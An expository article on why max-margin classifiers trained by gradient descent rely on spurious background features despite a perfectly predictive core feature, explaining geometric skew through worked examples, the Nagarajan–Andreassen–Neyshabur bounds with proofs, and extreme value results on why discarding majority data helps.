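# Why max-margin classifiers use spurious features even when a core feature fully predicts the label

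## The puzzle: a perfect feature is available and the classifier still uses another

A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that hold only in the training data. Machine learning researchers call it a spurious correlation when a feature correlates with the label during training but may not do so on new data. It is easy to see why a classifier uses such a feature when it has nothing better. It is harder to explain why a classifier that has a perfect feature also puts weight on an imperfect one.

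The usual illustration involves cows. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed three photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels described water and shoreline but no animal, and for another seaside picture the closest label was "mammal". Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but the paper also measured error rates on pictures from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras fixed in one spot. A network trained on pictures from ten sites mislabelled 19% of animal pictures from those sites and 41% from new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, so the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites.

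*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) added camels to the example and presented it as a thought experiment, without training a network on it. Most of the cows in the training set stand on grass, and most of the camels stand in deserts. A network can classify nearly all of these pictures correctly by separating green ones from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow standing on sand. People still use the example because it clearly separates the animal's shape, which determines the label, from the background, which only tends to agree with it.

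### Core features, spurious features and the two groups

Shape is the core feature here because its relation to the label is the same in training and at test time (many papers call such features "invariant" or "stable"). Background is the spurious feature because its relation to the label can change, even if it predicts the training labels very well. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, compared with 90% in another. This variation is a sign that a classifier should not rely on the pasture.

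*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) defines core features as those used by the classifier with the lowest worst-case error across all the data distributions it might be applied to. All other features are spurious.

A spurious feature splits the training set into a majority group, where the feature agrees with the label (cows on grass, camels on sand), and a minority group, where it doesn't. Write p for the fraction of points in the majority group, so that p = 0.5 means no spurious correlation. A drawing in Nagarajan's slides for a talk on the paper shows 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass, so p = 0.9. A classifier that used only the background would score 90% on this set while getting every minority point wrong. Average accuracy hides this failure. *An investigation of why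 overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that enlarging a model well past the size at which it fits its training data can improve average test error while worsening the error on minority groups.

### Margin, norm and the max-margin problem

A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds the products up and takes the sign of the total as its answer. With one core coordinate and one spurious coordinate, the output is

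f(x) = w_core · x_core + w_sp · x_sp + b

where b is a constant, the intercept. Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The margin of a training point is y · f(x), which is positive exactly when the classifier gets the point right. The question of whether the classifier uses the background is now the question of whether w_sp differs from zero.

Doubling w and b doubles every margin and changes no answer, so a margin means little until one fixes the scale. The Euclidean norm ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, does that job. A correctly classified point lies at a distance of its margin divided by ‖w‖ from the decision boundary. Require every training point to have a margin of at least 1, then look for the smallest norm that manages it, and the result is the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest point:

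minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i

The max-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine, minimizes ‖w‖² while giving every point a margin of at least 1. A coordinate with the values ±1 needs a weight of 1 to give every point that margin, while a coordinate with the values ±2 needs only half that weight, which gives a quarter of the squared norm.

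The points with a margin of exactly 1 are the support vectors. Deleting all the other points would not change the classifier. The weight vector is a sum of the support vectors, each multiplied by its label and a non-negative number.

### Why gradient descent ends up there

People mostly train classifiers by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower a loss. For two classes, this is usually the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)) for a point with margin m. The exponential loss, e^(−m), behaves almost identically when m is large and is easier to work with. Neither loss includes the norm of the weights or the constraint that margins be at least 1.

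Gradient descent finds the max-margin direction anyway, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). Their theorem needs linearly separable data (some linear classifier gets every training point right), a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, and a step size below a threshold that depends on the data. The starting point can be anything. After t steps the weights are

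w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ solves the max-margin problem and the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded. The norm of w(t) therefore goes to infinity, as it must: once a classifier separates the data, scaling it up always lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum at any finite weight. The direction w(t)/‖w(t)‖ does settle, though very slowly, and it settles on the direction of ŵ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares this with linear regression, where the minimum-norm solution plays the same part. In both cases infinitely many classifiers or predictors fit the training data perfectly, and the theory singles out one.

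To see where the margin comes from, look at a single step. Under the exponential loss, gradient descent moves the weights along

Σ e^(−mᵢ) · yᵢ · xᵢ

so each point pulls on the weights with a strength of e to the minus its margin. Suppose the direction of w has more or less stopped changing, and one point has a margin of g while another, twice as far from the boundary, has 2g. At g = 1 the farther point pulls about 37% as hard as the nearer one. As the norm grows, g grows with it, and at g = 10 the farther point pulls with less than one part in twenty thousand of the nearer one's strength. Before long the nearest points supply practically the whole update. Since the norm grows without limit, these late updates swamp whatever the weights were at the start, and w turns into a non-negative combination of the nearest points. That is the very condition which marks out the max-margin solution.

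This sketch assumes that the direction converges, which is part of what needs proving. Soudry and colleagues prove it by substituting the formula for w(t) into the update rule. At each step, ŵ log t grows by about ŵ/t, which cancels the leading term of the gradient. The remaining terms shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, except on certain degenerate datasets, which they treat separately.

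The theorem covers only plain gradient descent on classifiers without an intercept. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias. One can add an intercept b by appending a constant coordinate of 1 to every input, but gradient descent then approaches the minimiser of ‖w‖² + b², which can differ a little from the standard max-margin classifier. For a linear model under plain gradient descent, whether training puts weight on the background in the long run depends on whether the max-margin classifier does.

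### Two older explanations

The best-known explanation for why a classifier might use a spurious feature is that the core feature is noisy. If the shape of the animal is sometimes hard to make out, the background carries information that the shape does not, and the most accurate classifier on the training distribution has to use both. In Arjovsky and colleagues' first worked example, the label equals the core feature plus noise, the spurious feature equals the label plus separate noise, and a least-squares fit puts weight on both features. Nagarajan's slides call this the field's de facto framework and list theoretical guarantees and synthetic benchmarks based on it.

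The account is correct for the cases it covers, and some of them are important in practice. For example, a noisy core feature is one reason why removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy. But the account doesn't explain why a classifier would use a spurious feature when the core feature is perfect. Nagarajan and colleagues show this with a Gaussian example in which the core and spurious features are both noisy versions of the label. As the noise in the core feature shrinks to zero, the most accurate classifier approaches one that uses the core feature alone, just as a clear view of a camel is enough to label a photograph whatever the background.

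The other explanation is that the core feature predicts the label perfectly but is harder to compute. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs only one piece, while a "slab" feature, where the classes occupy alternating intervals along a line, needs several.

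They then trained networks on data with both kinds, each sufficient on its own. For a network with one hidden layer, they proved that gradient descent puts nearly all the weight on the one-cut feature and leaves the weights on a three-stretch slab feature close to their random starting values. In experiments, larger networks also relied almost entirely on one feature. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit (zero or one) stacked on a photograph (car or truck), and each part fully predicted the label. Randomly replacing the photographs did not change the trained networks' predictions, but randomly replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of the same architectures, trained on the photographs alone, classified 95.4% of them correctly. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later rigorously defined the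 bias for one-hidden-layer networks and established that it occurs in them.

The simplicity account applies even when the simple feature is imperfect. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the simplest feature allowed only 95% accuracy and the slab features allowed 100%, yet the networks stayed at about 95%. But the account requires the spurious feature to be simpler than the core feature. If a single cut on the core feature separates the classes, the spurious feature cannot be any simpler, so simplicity cannot explain why the classifier uses it.

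The networks in these experiments also ended up with a small margin, although a boundary that used all the features would have had a larger one. A max-margin classifier has the largest margin a linear classifier can have, so a preference for simplicity at the expense of margin cannot explain its use of the background. Shah and colleagues argued that the linear setting cannot reproduce the fragility of real networks, because a max-margin classifier is robust to small perturbations by construction.

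An experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues suggests that a max-margin classifier can use a spurious feature even when the other features are enough to separate the classes. They made a two-class task from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the first five digits against the last five. A layer of fixed random weights turned each image into enough features for a linear classifier to separate the training data. They then added one more feature, with value +B or −B, to stand in for the background colour. Its sign agreed with the label in a fraction p of the training points and in none of the test points. As they raised p from 0.5 to 1, the max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily, even though the added feature was wrong for some training points at every p below 1.

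### Five assumptions that make the task easy

One can always get a classifier to fail by making its task awkward enough. Nagarajan and colleagues went in the opposite direction and wrote down five conditions, each of which rules out one cheap way of producing the failure:

1. **The core feature is fully predictive.** On every distribution the classifier might meet, some classifier that uses only core features makes no errors. The noise explanation needs this to be false.
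2. **The core feature has the same distribution in training and at test time.** Backgrounds may shift, but the mix of animal shapes may not. Otherwise test accuracy could drop simply because the test animals were harder to recognise.
3. **The two features are independent given the label.** Once you know that the animal is a camel, the background tells you nothing more about its exact shape. That excludes data in which shape and background fit together in some special geometric pattern.
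4. **The spurious feature is a single number with two values in training, +B and −B.** It is grass or sand, with nothing in between. A carefully designed continuous feature could cause trouble of its own, and so could hundreds of weak spurious features that add up to a strong one. The restriction applies only to training, so a test can still try values outside this pair.
5. **The features occupy separate coordinates.** The input consists of the core coordinates followed by the spurious one, with no mixing, so a classifier can ignore the background by setting one weight to zero. (A rotation of the whole input would make no difference to the methods in question.)

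The five conditions are meant to make the task easier for the classifier, not to describe real photographs. Nagarajan and colleagues say that the second looks unrealistic, since the types of cow and camel would vary from place to place. Dropping any one condition gives the classifier a separate way to fail. If a max-margin classifier still puts weight on the background when all five hold, the cause must be more basic than the complications they exclude. The digit task belongs to this class of easy tasks.

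### Four points

The smallest dataset that meets all five conditions has two coordinates. Set x_core = y, so that every cow has the value +1 and every camel −1. Set x_sp = yB with probability p and −yB otherwise, with p at least 0.5 and below 1. However many examples one draws, they fall on just four points, and provided that all four occur, the max-margin problem has four constraints:

- cow on grass: w_core + B·w_sp + b ≥ 1
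- camel on sand: w_core + B·w_sp − b ≥ 1
- cow on sand: w_core − B·w_sp + b ≥ 1
- camel on grass: w_core − B·w_sp − b ≥ 1

The terms B·w_sp and b appear with every combination of signs, so the four lines together amount to a single condition:

w_core ≥ 1 + B·|w_sp| + |b|

Any weight on the background, positive or negative, forces the core weight up. A positive w_sp raises the margin for the majority group but lowers it by the same amount for the minority group, so w_core has to increase to compensate. This means w_core is at least 1. The squared norm w_core² + w_sp² is therefore also at least 1, and it equals 1 only when w_core = 1 and w_sp = 0. The intercept is then zero too, so the max-margin classifier uses only the shape.

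This calculation does not depend on the fraction p. A thousand cows on grass impose the same inequality as one, so the answer is the same whether the correlation is 50% or 99.9%. A single exception, such as one cow on sand, is enough to give this result. Adding its inequality to the one for a camel on sand cancels the background and intercept terms and leaves 2·w_core ≥ 2, so w_sp = 0 again gives the smallest norm.

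If the last exception is removed, so that p = 1, the solution changes abruptly. Only the majority constraints remain, and the smallest-norm weights that satisfy them are w_core = 1/(1 + B²) and w_sp = B/(1 + B²). With B = 2, the background gets twice the weight of the shape. A cow on sand then has a margin of −3/5, so the classifier labels it a camel, an error that a single cow on sand in the training set would have prevented.

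The four-point dataset seems to contain every element of the cow and camel example: a perfect core feature, a background that usually agrees with the label, a large majority group and a small minority group. Its max-margin classifier gives the background no weight at any p below 1. The digit task meets the same five conditions and has many exceptions in its training set, but its max-margin classifier does use the background, and more heavily as p rises.

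## Geometric skew: why few exceptions make the spurious feature cheap

In the four-point dataset, every cow has the core value +1 and every camel −1. All the points are therefore the same distance from the boundary that ignores the background, and the smallest core weight that gives one of them the required margin does the same for all. In real images, some animals are easy to recognise by shape and others are hard, so core weights large enough for the hard ones give the easy ones more margin than required.

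That surplus makes a spurious feature useful to a max-margin classifier. Suppose the animals that are hardest to classify all belong to the majority group. A positive weight on the background then adds margin where the core feature is weakest. It takes margin away from the minority points, but they have more than they need. In slides for a talk on their paper, Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of a "non-degenerate" geometry, in which points differ in how easily the core features separate them, and the tendency of training to maximise the margin.

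### The cost of using core features alone, and the cost of the alternative

The max-margin classifier is the separating classifier with the smallest norm, so it uses the background if doing so gives a smaller norm than using shape alone. In a training set of 1,000 photographs, 10 might be exceptions to the background rule. A classifier that uses only shape needs enough weight on the core features for the hardest of the 1,000 animals. Another classifier could put enough weight on the background to classify the 990 majority photographs, and use shape mainly for the 10 exceptions. The weight on the background pushes those 10 toward the wrong label, so shape has to outweigh it. This classifier can still have the smaller norm if the 10 are easy to separate by shape.

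Nagarajan and colleagues express the two costs as norms. Core features may occupy many coordinates, so from here on w_core can be a vector, and w_core · x_core is the weighted sum of the core coordinates. For any group T of training points, define

v(T) = the core weights w of smallest norm such that yᵢ · (w · x_core,i + b) ≥ 1 for every point i in T

The intercept b can take any value and does not count towards the norm. ‖v(all)‖ is the norm needed to separate the whole training set using core features alone, and ‖v(minority)‖ is the norm needed to separate only the minority group using those features. The second norm is never larger than the first, because v(all) already gives every minority point a margin of at least 1.

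The geometric skew is the gap between these norms. Their ratio is a convenient measure of it:

κ = ‖v(minority)‖ / ‖v(all)‖

A ratio of 1 means no skew, and a ratio close to 0 means that separating the exceptions takes a much smaller weight norm than separating the full dataset. It is also a ratio of distances, since the nearest point in a group T lies 1/‖v(T)‖ from the group's best core-only boundary. If κ = 1/4, the best boundary for the minority group alone is four times as far from its nearest point as the best boundary for the full dataset.

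This definition depends on norms, not on numbers of points. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for testing classifiers on spurious correlations, describes geometric skew as an imbalance between groups of data points. An imbalance often produces a skew, but one can occur without the other. In the four-point dataset, κ is exactly 1 even when 99.9% of the points belong to the majority group.

### A worked example

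A small change to the four-point dataset creates a skew. Majority points keep the core value y and the spurious value +B·y. Minority points have the core value m·y and the spurious value −B·y, where m is at least 1. With m = 4, animals on the wrong background have a shape signal four times as strong as the others.

The intercept helps one class and hurts the other by the same amount, so it is zero in the best solution. Two constraints remain:

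- majority: w_core + B·w_sp ≥ 1
- minority: m·w_core − B·w_sp ≥ 1

Adding them cancels the background and leaves (1 + m)·w_core ≥ 2. If both constraints hold with equality,

w_core = 2/(1 + m) and B·w_sp = (m − 1)/(m + 1)

For B = 2 and m = 4, the weights are w_core = 0.4 and w_sp = 0.3. Every training point has a margin of 1, because the margin is 0.4 + 0.6 for majority points and 1.6 − 0.6 for minority points. The norm is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs w_core = 1 to give the majority points a margin of 1, so its norm is 1, twice as large.

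To confirm that no other separating classifier is cheaper, one can check that the weights are a non-negative combination of the support vectors, each multiplied by its label. Here the support vectors give (1, 2) and (4, −2), and

0.2 · (1, 2) + 0.05 · (4, −2) = (0.4, 0.3)

Both coefficients are positive, so this is the max-margin classifier. The same check works for other values of m up to 1 + 2B², which is 9 when B = 2. For larger m, the minority points have more than enough margin, so the solution is the same as for the four-point dataset with no exceptions.

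The core-only boundary is a vertical line, with the majority points at a distance of 1 and the minority points at a distance of 4. Tilting the line moves it away from the majority and towards the minority, and at the best angle all the points lie at a distance of 2. The max-margin criterion depends only on the distance to the nearest point, which the tilt doubles, so halving the minority's distance doesn't count against the tilted line.

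If a majority cow with a core value of 1 moves from grass to sand, its margin drops from 1 to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier labels it a camel. The core-only classifier would give it a margin of 1 on either background. A minority cow that moves from sand to grass is still classified correctly, with a margin of 2.2, so the errors fall on the animals that are hard to recognise by shape.

In general, flipping the spurious feature lowers a majority point's margin by 2B·w_sp. That margin starts at 1, so the classifier gets the flipped point wrong once B·w_sp exceeds 1/2, which happens when m is greater than 3. At m = 1 the points are those of the four-point dataset, and the formula correctly gives a spurious weight of zero. If m is slightly below 1, the exceptions are the animals that are harder to separate, and the spurious weight becomes negative even if 99% of the backgrounds agree with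 the label. The sign of the weight therefore depends here on which group is harder to separate, not on the direction of the correlation.

### Getting the same skew without linking shape to background

The example violates the third of the five conditions for an easy task, which requires the two features to be independent given the label. Among cows, you can tell from the background how strong the shape signal is. This artificial link might be the only reason the classifier uses the background.

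A random sample can produce the same geometry even when an animal's difficulty is unrelated to its background. Suppose 5% of all animals are hard, with a core value of y, and the other 95% are easy, with a core value of 4y. Draw 990 majority photographs and 10 exceptions, five of each animal. The majority group will almost certainly contain hard cows and hard camels, while the probability that all 10 exceptions are easy is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are all easy, the binding constraints are the same two as above, and the max-margin classifier is again (0.4, 0.3) for B = 2. The easy animals in the majority group don't affect it, because their margins are 2.2. If even one exception is hard, the spurious weight is zero.

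Here the features are independent in the population, and the skew comes from the small number of exceptions. With 500 exceptions, it would be practically impossible for all of them to be easy. Nagarajan and colleagues rely on the broader regularity that the norm needed to separate a set of images grows with the size of the set. They treat this as an empirical observation and do not derive it.

### The theorem

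For richer data, one usually cannot solve for the weights by hand. Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on B·w_sp that depend only on the norms. They bound this product rather than w_sp alone because the product is the amount of margin that the background adds or removes.

The lower bound needs a slightly stricter version of v(minority). Let ṽ(minority) be the core weights of smallest norm that give every minority point a margin of at least 1 and every majority point a margin of at least 0, so that no majority point falls on the wrong side. The extra requirement cannot reduce the norm, and in the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR10 (a standard collection of small colour photographs) the two norms are nearly equal. Let κ′ = ‖ṽ(minority)‖ / ‖v(all)‖.

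The lower bound, in the form that the appendix proof gives, is

B·w_sp ≥ 1 − 2·√(κ′² + 1/(4B²‖v(all)‖²))

provided that 4‖ṽ(minority)‖² + 1/B² ≤ ‖v(majority)‖². The upper bound is

B·|w_sp| ≤ the smaller of 1/κ − 1 and B·‖v(all)‖

provided that the minority group is no more expensive to separate than the majority group. A small κ pushes the lower bound up, so the classifier has to use the background. A κ close to 1 pushes the upper bound down to zero, so it cannot use the background much.

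The paper's main text gives a simpler, informal version for B = 1, in which w_sp lies between 1 − 2√κ and 1/κ − 1. This version omits the term 1/(4B²‖v(all)‖²), and without it the lower bound can be false. If the core feature equals the label, B = 1 and there are no exceptions, then κ = 0 and the informal version implies that w_sp is at least 1, but the true value is 1/2. With the term included, the lower bound is 0, which is correct but uninformative. The full theorem in the appendix includes the term but leaves the ratio unsquared, although the proof gives it squared. Since the ratio is at most 1, the printed inequality still holds, but it is weaker. In the example with B = 2 and m = 4, it guarantees nothing, while the squared form gives a positive bound.

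### Proof of the lower bound

The first step of the argument is to construct a classifier that uses the background and has a fairly small norm, which gives an upper bound on the max-margin norm. The second is to show that the norm of a classifier with little weight on the background would exceed that bound.

For the construction, set the spurious weight to 1/B and the core weights to 2ṽ(minority), with the matching intercept also doubled. On a majority point, the background contributes a margin of 1 and the core part at least 0. On a minority point, the background takes away 1 and the core part contributes at least 2. Every point therefore has a margin of at least 1. (Nagarajan and colleagues fix the norm at 1 and look for the best mix of the two parts, which gives the same classifier up to scale.) The max-margin classifier w has the smallest norm of all the classifiers that separate the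 data with these margins, so

‖w‖ ≤ √(4‖ṽ(minority)‖² + 1/B²)

The factor of 4 arises because the classifier uses the background to classify the majority. Core weights of norm ‖ṽ(minority)‖ would be enough for the exceptions if the background were absent, but the background favors the wrong label on them, so the core weights have to double, which quadruples their squared norm.

Now suppose that the max-margin classifier puts only a little weight on the background, with B·|w_sp| below 1. (If it is 1 or more, the lower bound already holds.) The background adds at most B·|w_sp| to the margin of any point. The core part must supply the rest, which is at least 1 − B·|w_sp| on every training point. Dividing the core weights and the intercept by that number would give a core-only classifier with margins of at least 1, and no such classifier has a norm below ‖v(all)‖. Hence

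‖w‖ ≥ (1 − B·|w_sp|) · ‖v(all)‖

Together, the two inequalities leave room only for a sufficiently large spurious weight. Dividing by ‖v(all)‖ and rearranging gives

B·|w_sp| ≥ 1 − √(4κ′² + 1/(B²‖v(all)‖²))

and taking a factor of 2 out of the root turns this into the stated bound. The right-hand side is the proportion of the norm that the constructed classifier saves relative to the core-only one. If using the background in this way saves 30% of the norm, then B·|w_sp| must be at least 0.3.

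So far, the argument bounds only the size of the weight, which could still be negative. To rule that out, Nagarajan and colleagues repeat the second step on the majority group alone. The background contributes exactly B·w_sp to the margin in this group, so if the weight were negative, the core part would have to supply a margin of more than 1 and its norm would exceed ‖v(majority)‖. This is impossible if the constructed classifier has a norm of at most ‖v(majority)‖, which is the condition for the lower bound.

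### Proof of the upper bound

Whatever its sign, a spurious weight lowers the margin of one of the two groups by B·|w_sp|. The core part has to give that group a margin of at least 1 + B·|w_sp| to make up for it. The norm this takes is at least 1 + B·|w_sp| times the norm of the group's own core-only separator. By assumption, the minority group is the cheaper one, so in either case

‖w‖ ≥ (1 + B·|w_sp|) · ‖v(minority)‖

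But the core-only classifier v(all) also separates the data, so ‖w‖ ≤ ‖v(all)‖. Combining the two gives 1 + B·|w_sp| ≤ 1/κ. The other upper bound holds because w_sp is one component of w, so |w_sp| ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ ‖v(all)‖.

The proof requires only that the spurious feature takes the values +B and −B, that the core and spurious features have separate coordinates, and that the core features can separate the training data. Neither half of the proof uses the independence of the features, so the bounds also apply to the worked example.

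### Checking the bounds against the example

With B = 2 and m = 4, the minority group requires a core weight of 1/4 and the whole dataset requires a core weight of 1, so κ = 1/4. A weight of 1/4 also classifies the majority correctly, so κ′ = 1/4 too. The theorem's lower bound on B·w_sp is 1 − 2·√(1/16 + 1/16), or about 0.29. Its upper bound is 2, the smaller of 1/κ − 1 = 3 and B·‖v(all)‖ = 2. The true value is 0.6.

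The table compares the bounds with the exact solution for several values of m, with B = 2. The fourth column is the margin of a majority point after its background flips.

| m | κ | B·w_sp | Margin after flip | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | none | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.29 | 2 |
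| 9 | 0.11 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.45 | 2 |

The upper bound is exact at m = 1 and loose everywhere else. The lower bound takes effect only when m exceeds about 2.3, although the classifier uses the background as soon as m exceeds 1. When B = 2 and ‖v(all)‖ = 1, the lower bound also never exceeds 0.5, however easy the exceptions are. An error after a flip requires B·w_sp to be greater than 0.5, so in this example the theorem proves that the classifier relies on the background but not that it will make mistakes because of it.

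Nagarajan and colleagues say they did not intend the bounds to be numerically tight and skipped several possible improvements to keep the proof simple. For m = 4, the bounds are loose because they rely on overestimates of ‖w‖. The true norm is 0.5, but the constructed classifier has a norm of 0.71, and the upper bound uses the core-only norm of 1. Using 0.5 in both arguments would narrow the range for B·w_sp to between 0.5 and 1.

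### When the lower bound applies

The lower bound is positive when

4κ′² + 1/(B·‖v(all)‖)² < 1

This requires that the norm needed to fit the minority group using core features be less than half the norm needed for the full dataset, and that B·‖v(all)‖ be greater than 1. The second condition means that 1/B, the spurious weight needed to get a margin of 1 from the background alone, is less than ‖v(all)‖, the norm of the core-only classifier. If B is close to zero, there is hardly any spurious feature to use, and if ‖v(all)‖ is close to zero, the core-only classifier's norm is already so small that using another feature could not reduce it much.

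The scale of the spurious feature therefore matters, even though rescaling it adds no information about the label. If B falls from 2 to 0.5 in the worked example, with m still at 4, the solution becomes w_core = 0.8 and w_sp = 0.4, so the background contributes only 0.2 to the margin. A majority cow moved to sand keeps a margin of 0.6, and the classifier still labels it correctly. Raising B from 2 to 4 leaves the background's contribution at 0.6, because the spurious weight halves as the feature's magnitude doubles.

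Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that max-margin classifiers favour large-scale features in general. They first express the data in uncorrelated directions, each rescaled to a variance of 1. In these coordinates, the quantity that the max-margin classifier minimises is no longer the plain sum of squared weights but

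Σ u_k² / λ_k

where u_k is the weight on direction k and λ_k is the variance of the original data in that direction. A given weight costs less in a direction with a large variance. Increasing B stretches the data along the background axis, which makes the background cheaper to use in just this way.

The norm needed to fit the minority group depends on the data and on the margin the training method requires. The definition of κ assumes that both groups need a margin of 1, so one possible remedy is to require a different margin for each group. Nguyen, Nagarajan and Neyshabur (2021) interpret existing training algorithms as solutions to failure modes such as this one in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*.

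The fraction p does not appear in the theorem and matters only through its effect on the norms. Removing points from the minority group removes constraints on v(minority), so its norm cannot rise. Nagarajan and colleagues use this to explain the digit task. As p approaches 1, fewer exceptions remain, κ shrinks towards zero and the lower bound rises. As p falls to 0.5, the minority group grows to half the dataset and its norm becomes comparable to that of the whole, which lowers the upper bound. The two norms can still differ, though. If separating half the digits takes a norm 10% smaller than separating all of them, κ is 0.9 and the upper bound on B·w_sp is 0.11, even with no correlation between the added feature and the label.

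## Why larger groups need larger norms, and what the experiments found

A max-margin classifier relies more on the background as exceptions get rarer only if separating many points by core features requires a larger norm than separating a few.

Adding points never lowers the norm, but it doesn't always raise it. In the four-point dataset, the norm stays at 1 no matter how many animals we add. In the example where 5% of animals are hard to recognise, the norm rises from 1/4 to 1 once the sample includes a hard cow and a hard camel, then stays at 1 as we add more animals.

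Nagarajan and colleagues conjecture that the norm grows on real images because a larger sample contains rarer and harder points. In their slides, they restate the premise in terms of distance, with the gap between the core-only boundary and its nearest point shrinking as the training set grows. The spurious weight depends on how fast this gap shrinks.

### How far a sample reaches

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, object that the theorem gives no conditions on the data under which its lower bound is positive. They supply some using extreme value theory, which studies the probabilities of the largest and smallest values in a sample. The theory applies because a max-margin boundary depends only on the outermost points of each class.

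Their simplest case has one feature and two classes of unequal size. Suppose cows are centred at +4 and camels at −4, both with a standard normal spread, and the training set has 100 cows and 10,000 camels. The camel closest to the cows typically lies about 3.7 from the camel centre, at −0.3, while the cow closest to the camels lies only about 2.3 from the cow centre, at 1.7. The boundary falls midway between these two animals, at 0.7 instead of zero, and puts about 0.05% of new cows on the wrong side, 15 times the rate for a boundary at zero.

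When the classes are balanced but the groups inside them are not, the boundary tilts. Chaudhuri and colleagues put the centres of the four groups at core values of ±c and spurious values of ±B, and surround each centre with the same round cloud of points. One can get a rough version of their result by treating each cloud as a disc, of radius R for the majority groups and r for the minority groups. R is the larger, because a bigger sample reaches further from its centre. If the weight vector has length 1, the distances from the boundary to the nearest edge of each disc are

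- majority: c·w_core + B·w_sp − R
- minority: c·w_core − B·w_sp − r

With no weight on the background, the majority discs are closer to the boundary by R − r. Raising w_sp moves the boundary away from them and towards the minority discs, until the distances are equal at

B·w_sp = (R − r)/2

The tilt stops there, unless it has already reached the best direction for the majority groups, w_sp/w_core = B/c. The paper's theorems follow this pattern. If R − r exceeds 2B by a small correction, the classifier converges to the one it would be without minority points. If (R − r)/2B shrinks to zero as the groups grow, the classifier converges to one that uses only the core feature.

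### Which tails produce the tilt

For Gaussian clouds, the reach of n points is roughly √(2 log n), which keeps increasing with n. For points spread uniformly over a bounded region, the reach soon gets close to a fixed limit, so R and r are almost equal even when the groups differ greatly in size. The abstract attributes the effect to "heavy tails", which is a little misleading because Gaussian tails are enough to produce it, and extreme value theory classes those as light. The paper's definitions include distributions with heavy tails in the technical sense, such as the Pareto, but none of its theorems cover classifiers trained on them.

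The Gaussian effect also fades, very slowly, if the proportions of the two groups stay fixed. With 10,000 majority points and 100 minority points, the formula gives radii of 4.29 and 3.03, a gap of 1.26. With 100 million and 1 million, the gap is 0.81, and it continues towards zero. By the paper's criterion, a max-margin classifier on Gaussian groups with 1% exceptions and a fixed B will therefore eventually ignore the background, but only with more data than anyone will have. This doesn't happen in the paper's worked Gaussian example, because the minority's share of the training set shrinks as the set grows.

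The Gaussian case is also difficult to apply to the original puzzle because Gaussian classes always overlap a little, which means the core feature is not quite a perfect predictor over the whole population. Chaudhuri and colleagues keep the training data separable by moving the class centres further apart as the sample grows.

Bounded data can also satisfy the growing-norm premise, without any overlap. Suppose the core value times the label is uniform between 0 and 1, so that shape determines the label but some animals come arbitrarily close to the boundary. The nearest of n points is typically about 1/n from the boundary, and the norm needed to separate them grows in proportion to n. With B = 1, 990 majority points and 10 exceptions, and assuming for simplicity that the two classes are mirror images, the nearest core values are about 0.001 in the majority and 0.09 among the exceptions. Solving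 the two constraints gives w_core ≈ 22 and w_sp ≈ 0.98, and this w_sp is close to the largest value the theorem's lower bound could guarantee.

Yet few predictions depend on the background. If a majority animal changes background, the classifier gets it wrong only if its core value is below 0.98/22, as it is for about 4.5% of animals. With a hundred times as much data in the same proportions, κ and w_sp hardly change, but the share drops to about 0.05%. The theorem compares the background's contribution with a margin of 1, the margin of the nearest points, but most of these animals have far larger margins. That is why B·w_sp can stay near 1 while the direction of the weights approaches the core-only direction, as Chaudhuri and colleagues predict for bounded data. A small κ therefore isn't enough to predict how often the classifier will fail, which also depends on how many points lie about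 as close to the boundary as the support vectors.

If no animal comes closer to the boundary than some fixed distance, the norm eventually stops growing as the group gets larger. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) simulates this case with a core feature that is always at least 0.1 from the boundary. In small samples, the minority group's nearest point was much further away than that, which is the condition for a geometric skew. As the sample grew, the distance settled at 0.1 and the skew disappeared.

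### Why discarding data can help

People who train classifiers on unbalanced groups often discard majority points at random until the groups are equal in size. The same reasoning explains why this works. Ordinary learning theory doesn't explain it, because more classifiers can fit a smaller set of points, and the worst of them will be at least as bad as the worst before.

But training returns a classifier close to the max-margin one, not the worst one that fits the data. Discarding majority points shrinks the majority discs to the size of the minority discs, which removes the cause of the tilt. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian-type tails, this lowers the error on the worst group with high probability. It makes no difference on uniform data, because the extra majority points barely enlarge the majority discs.

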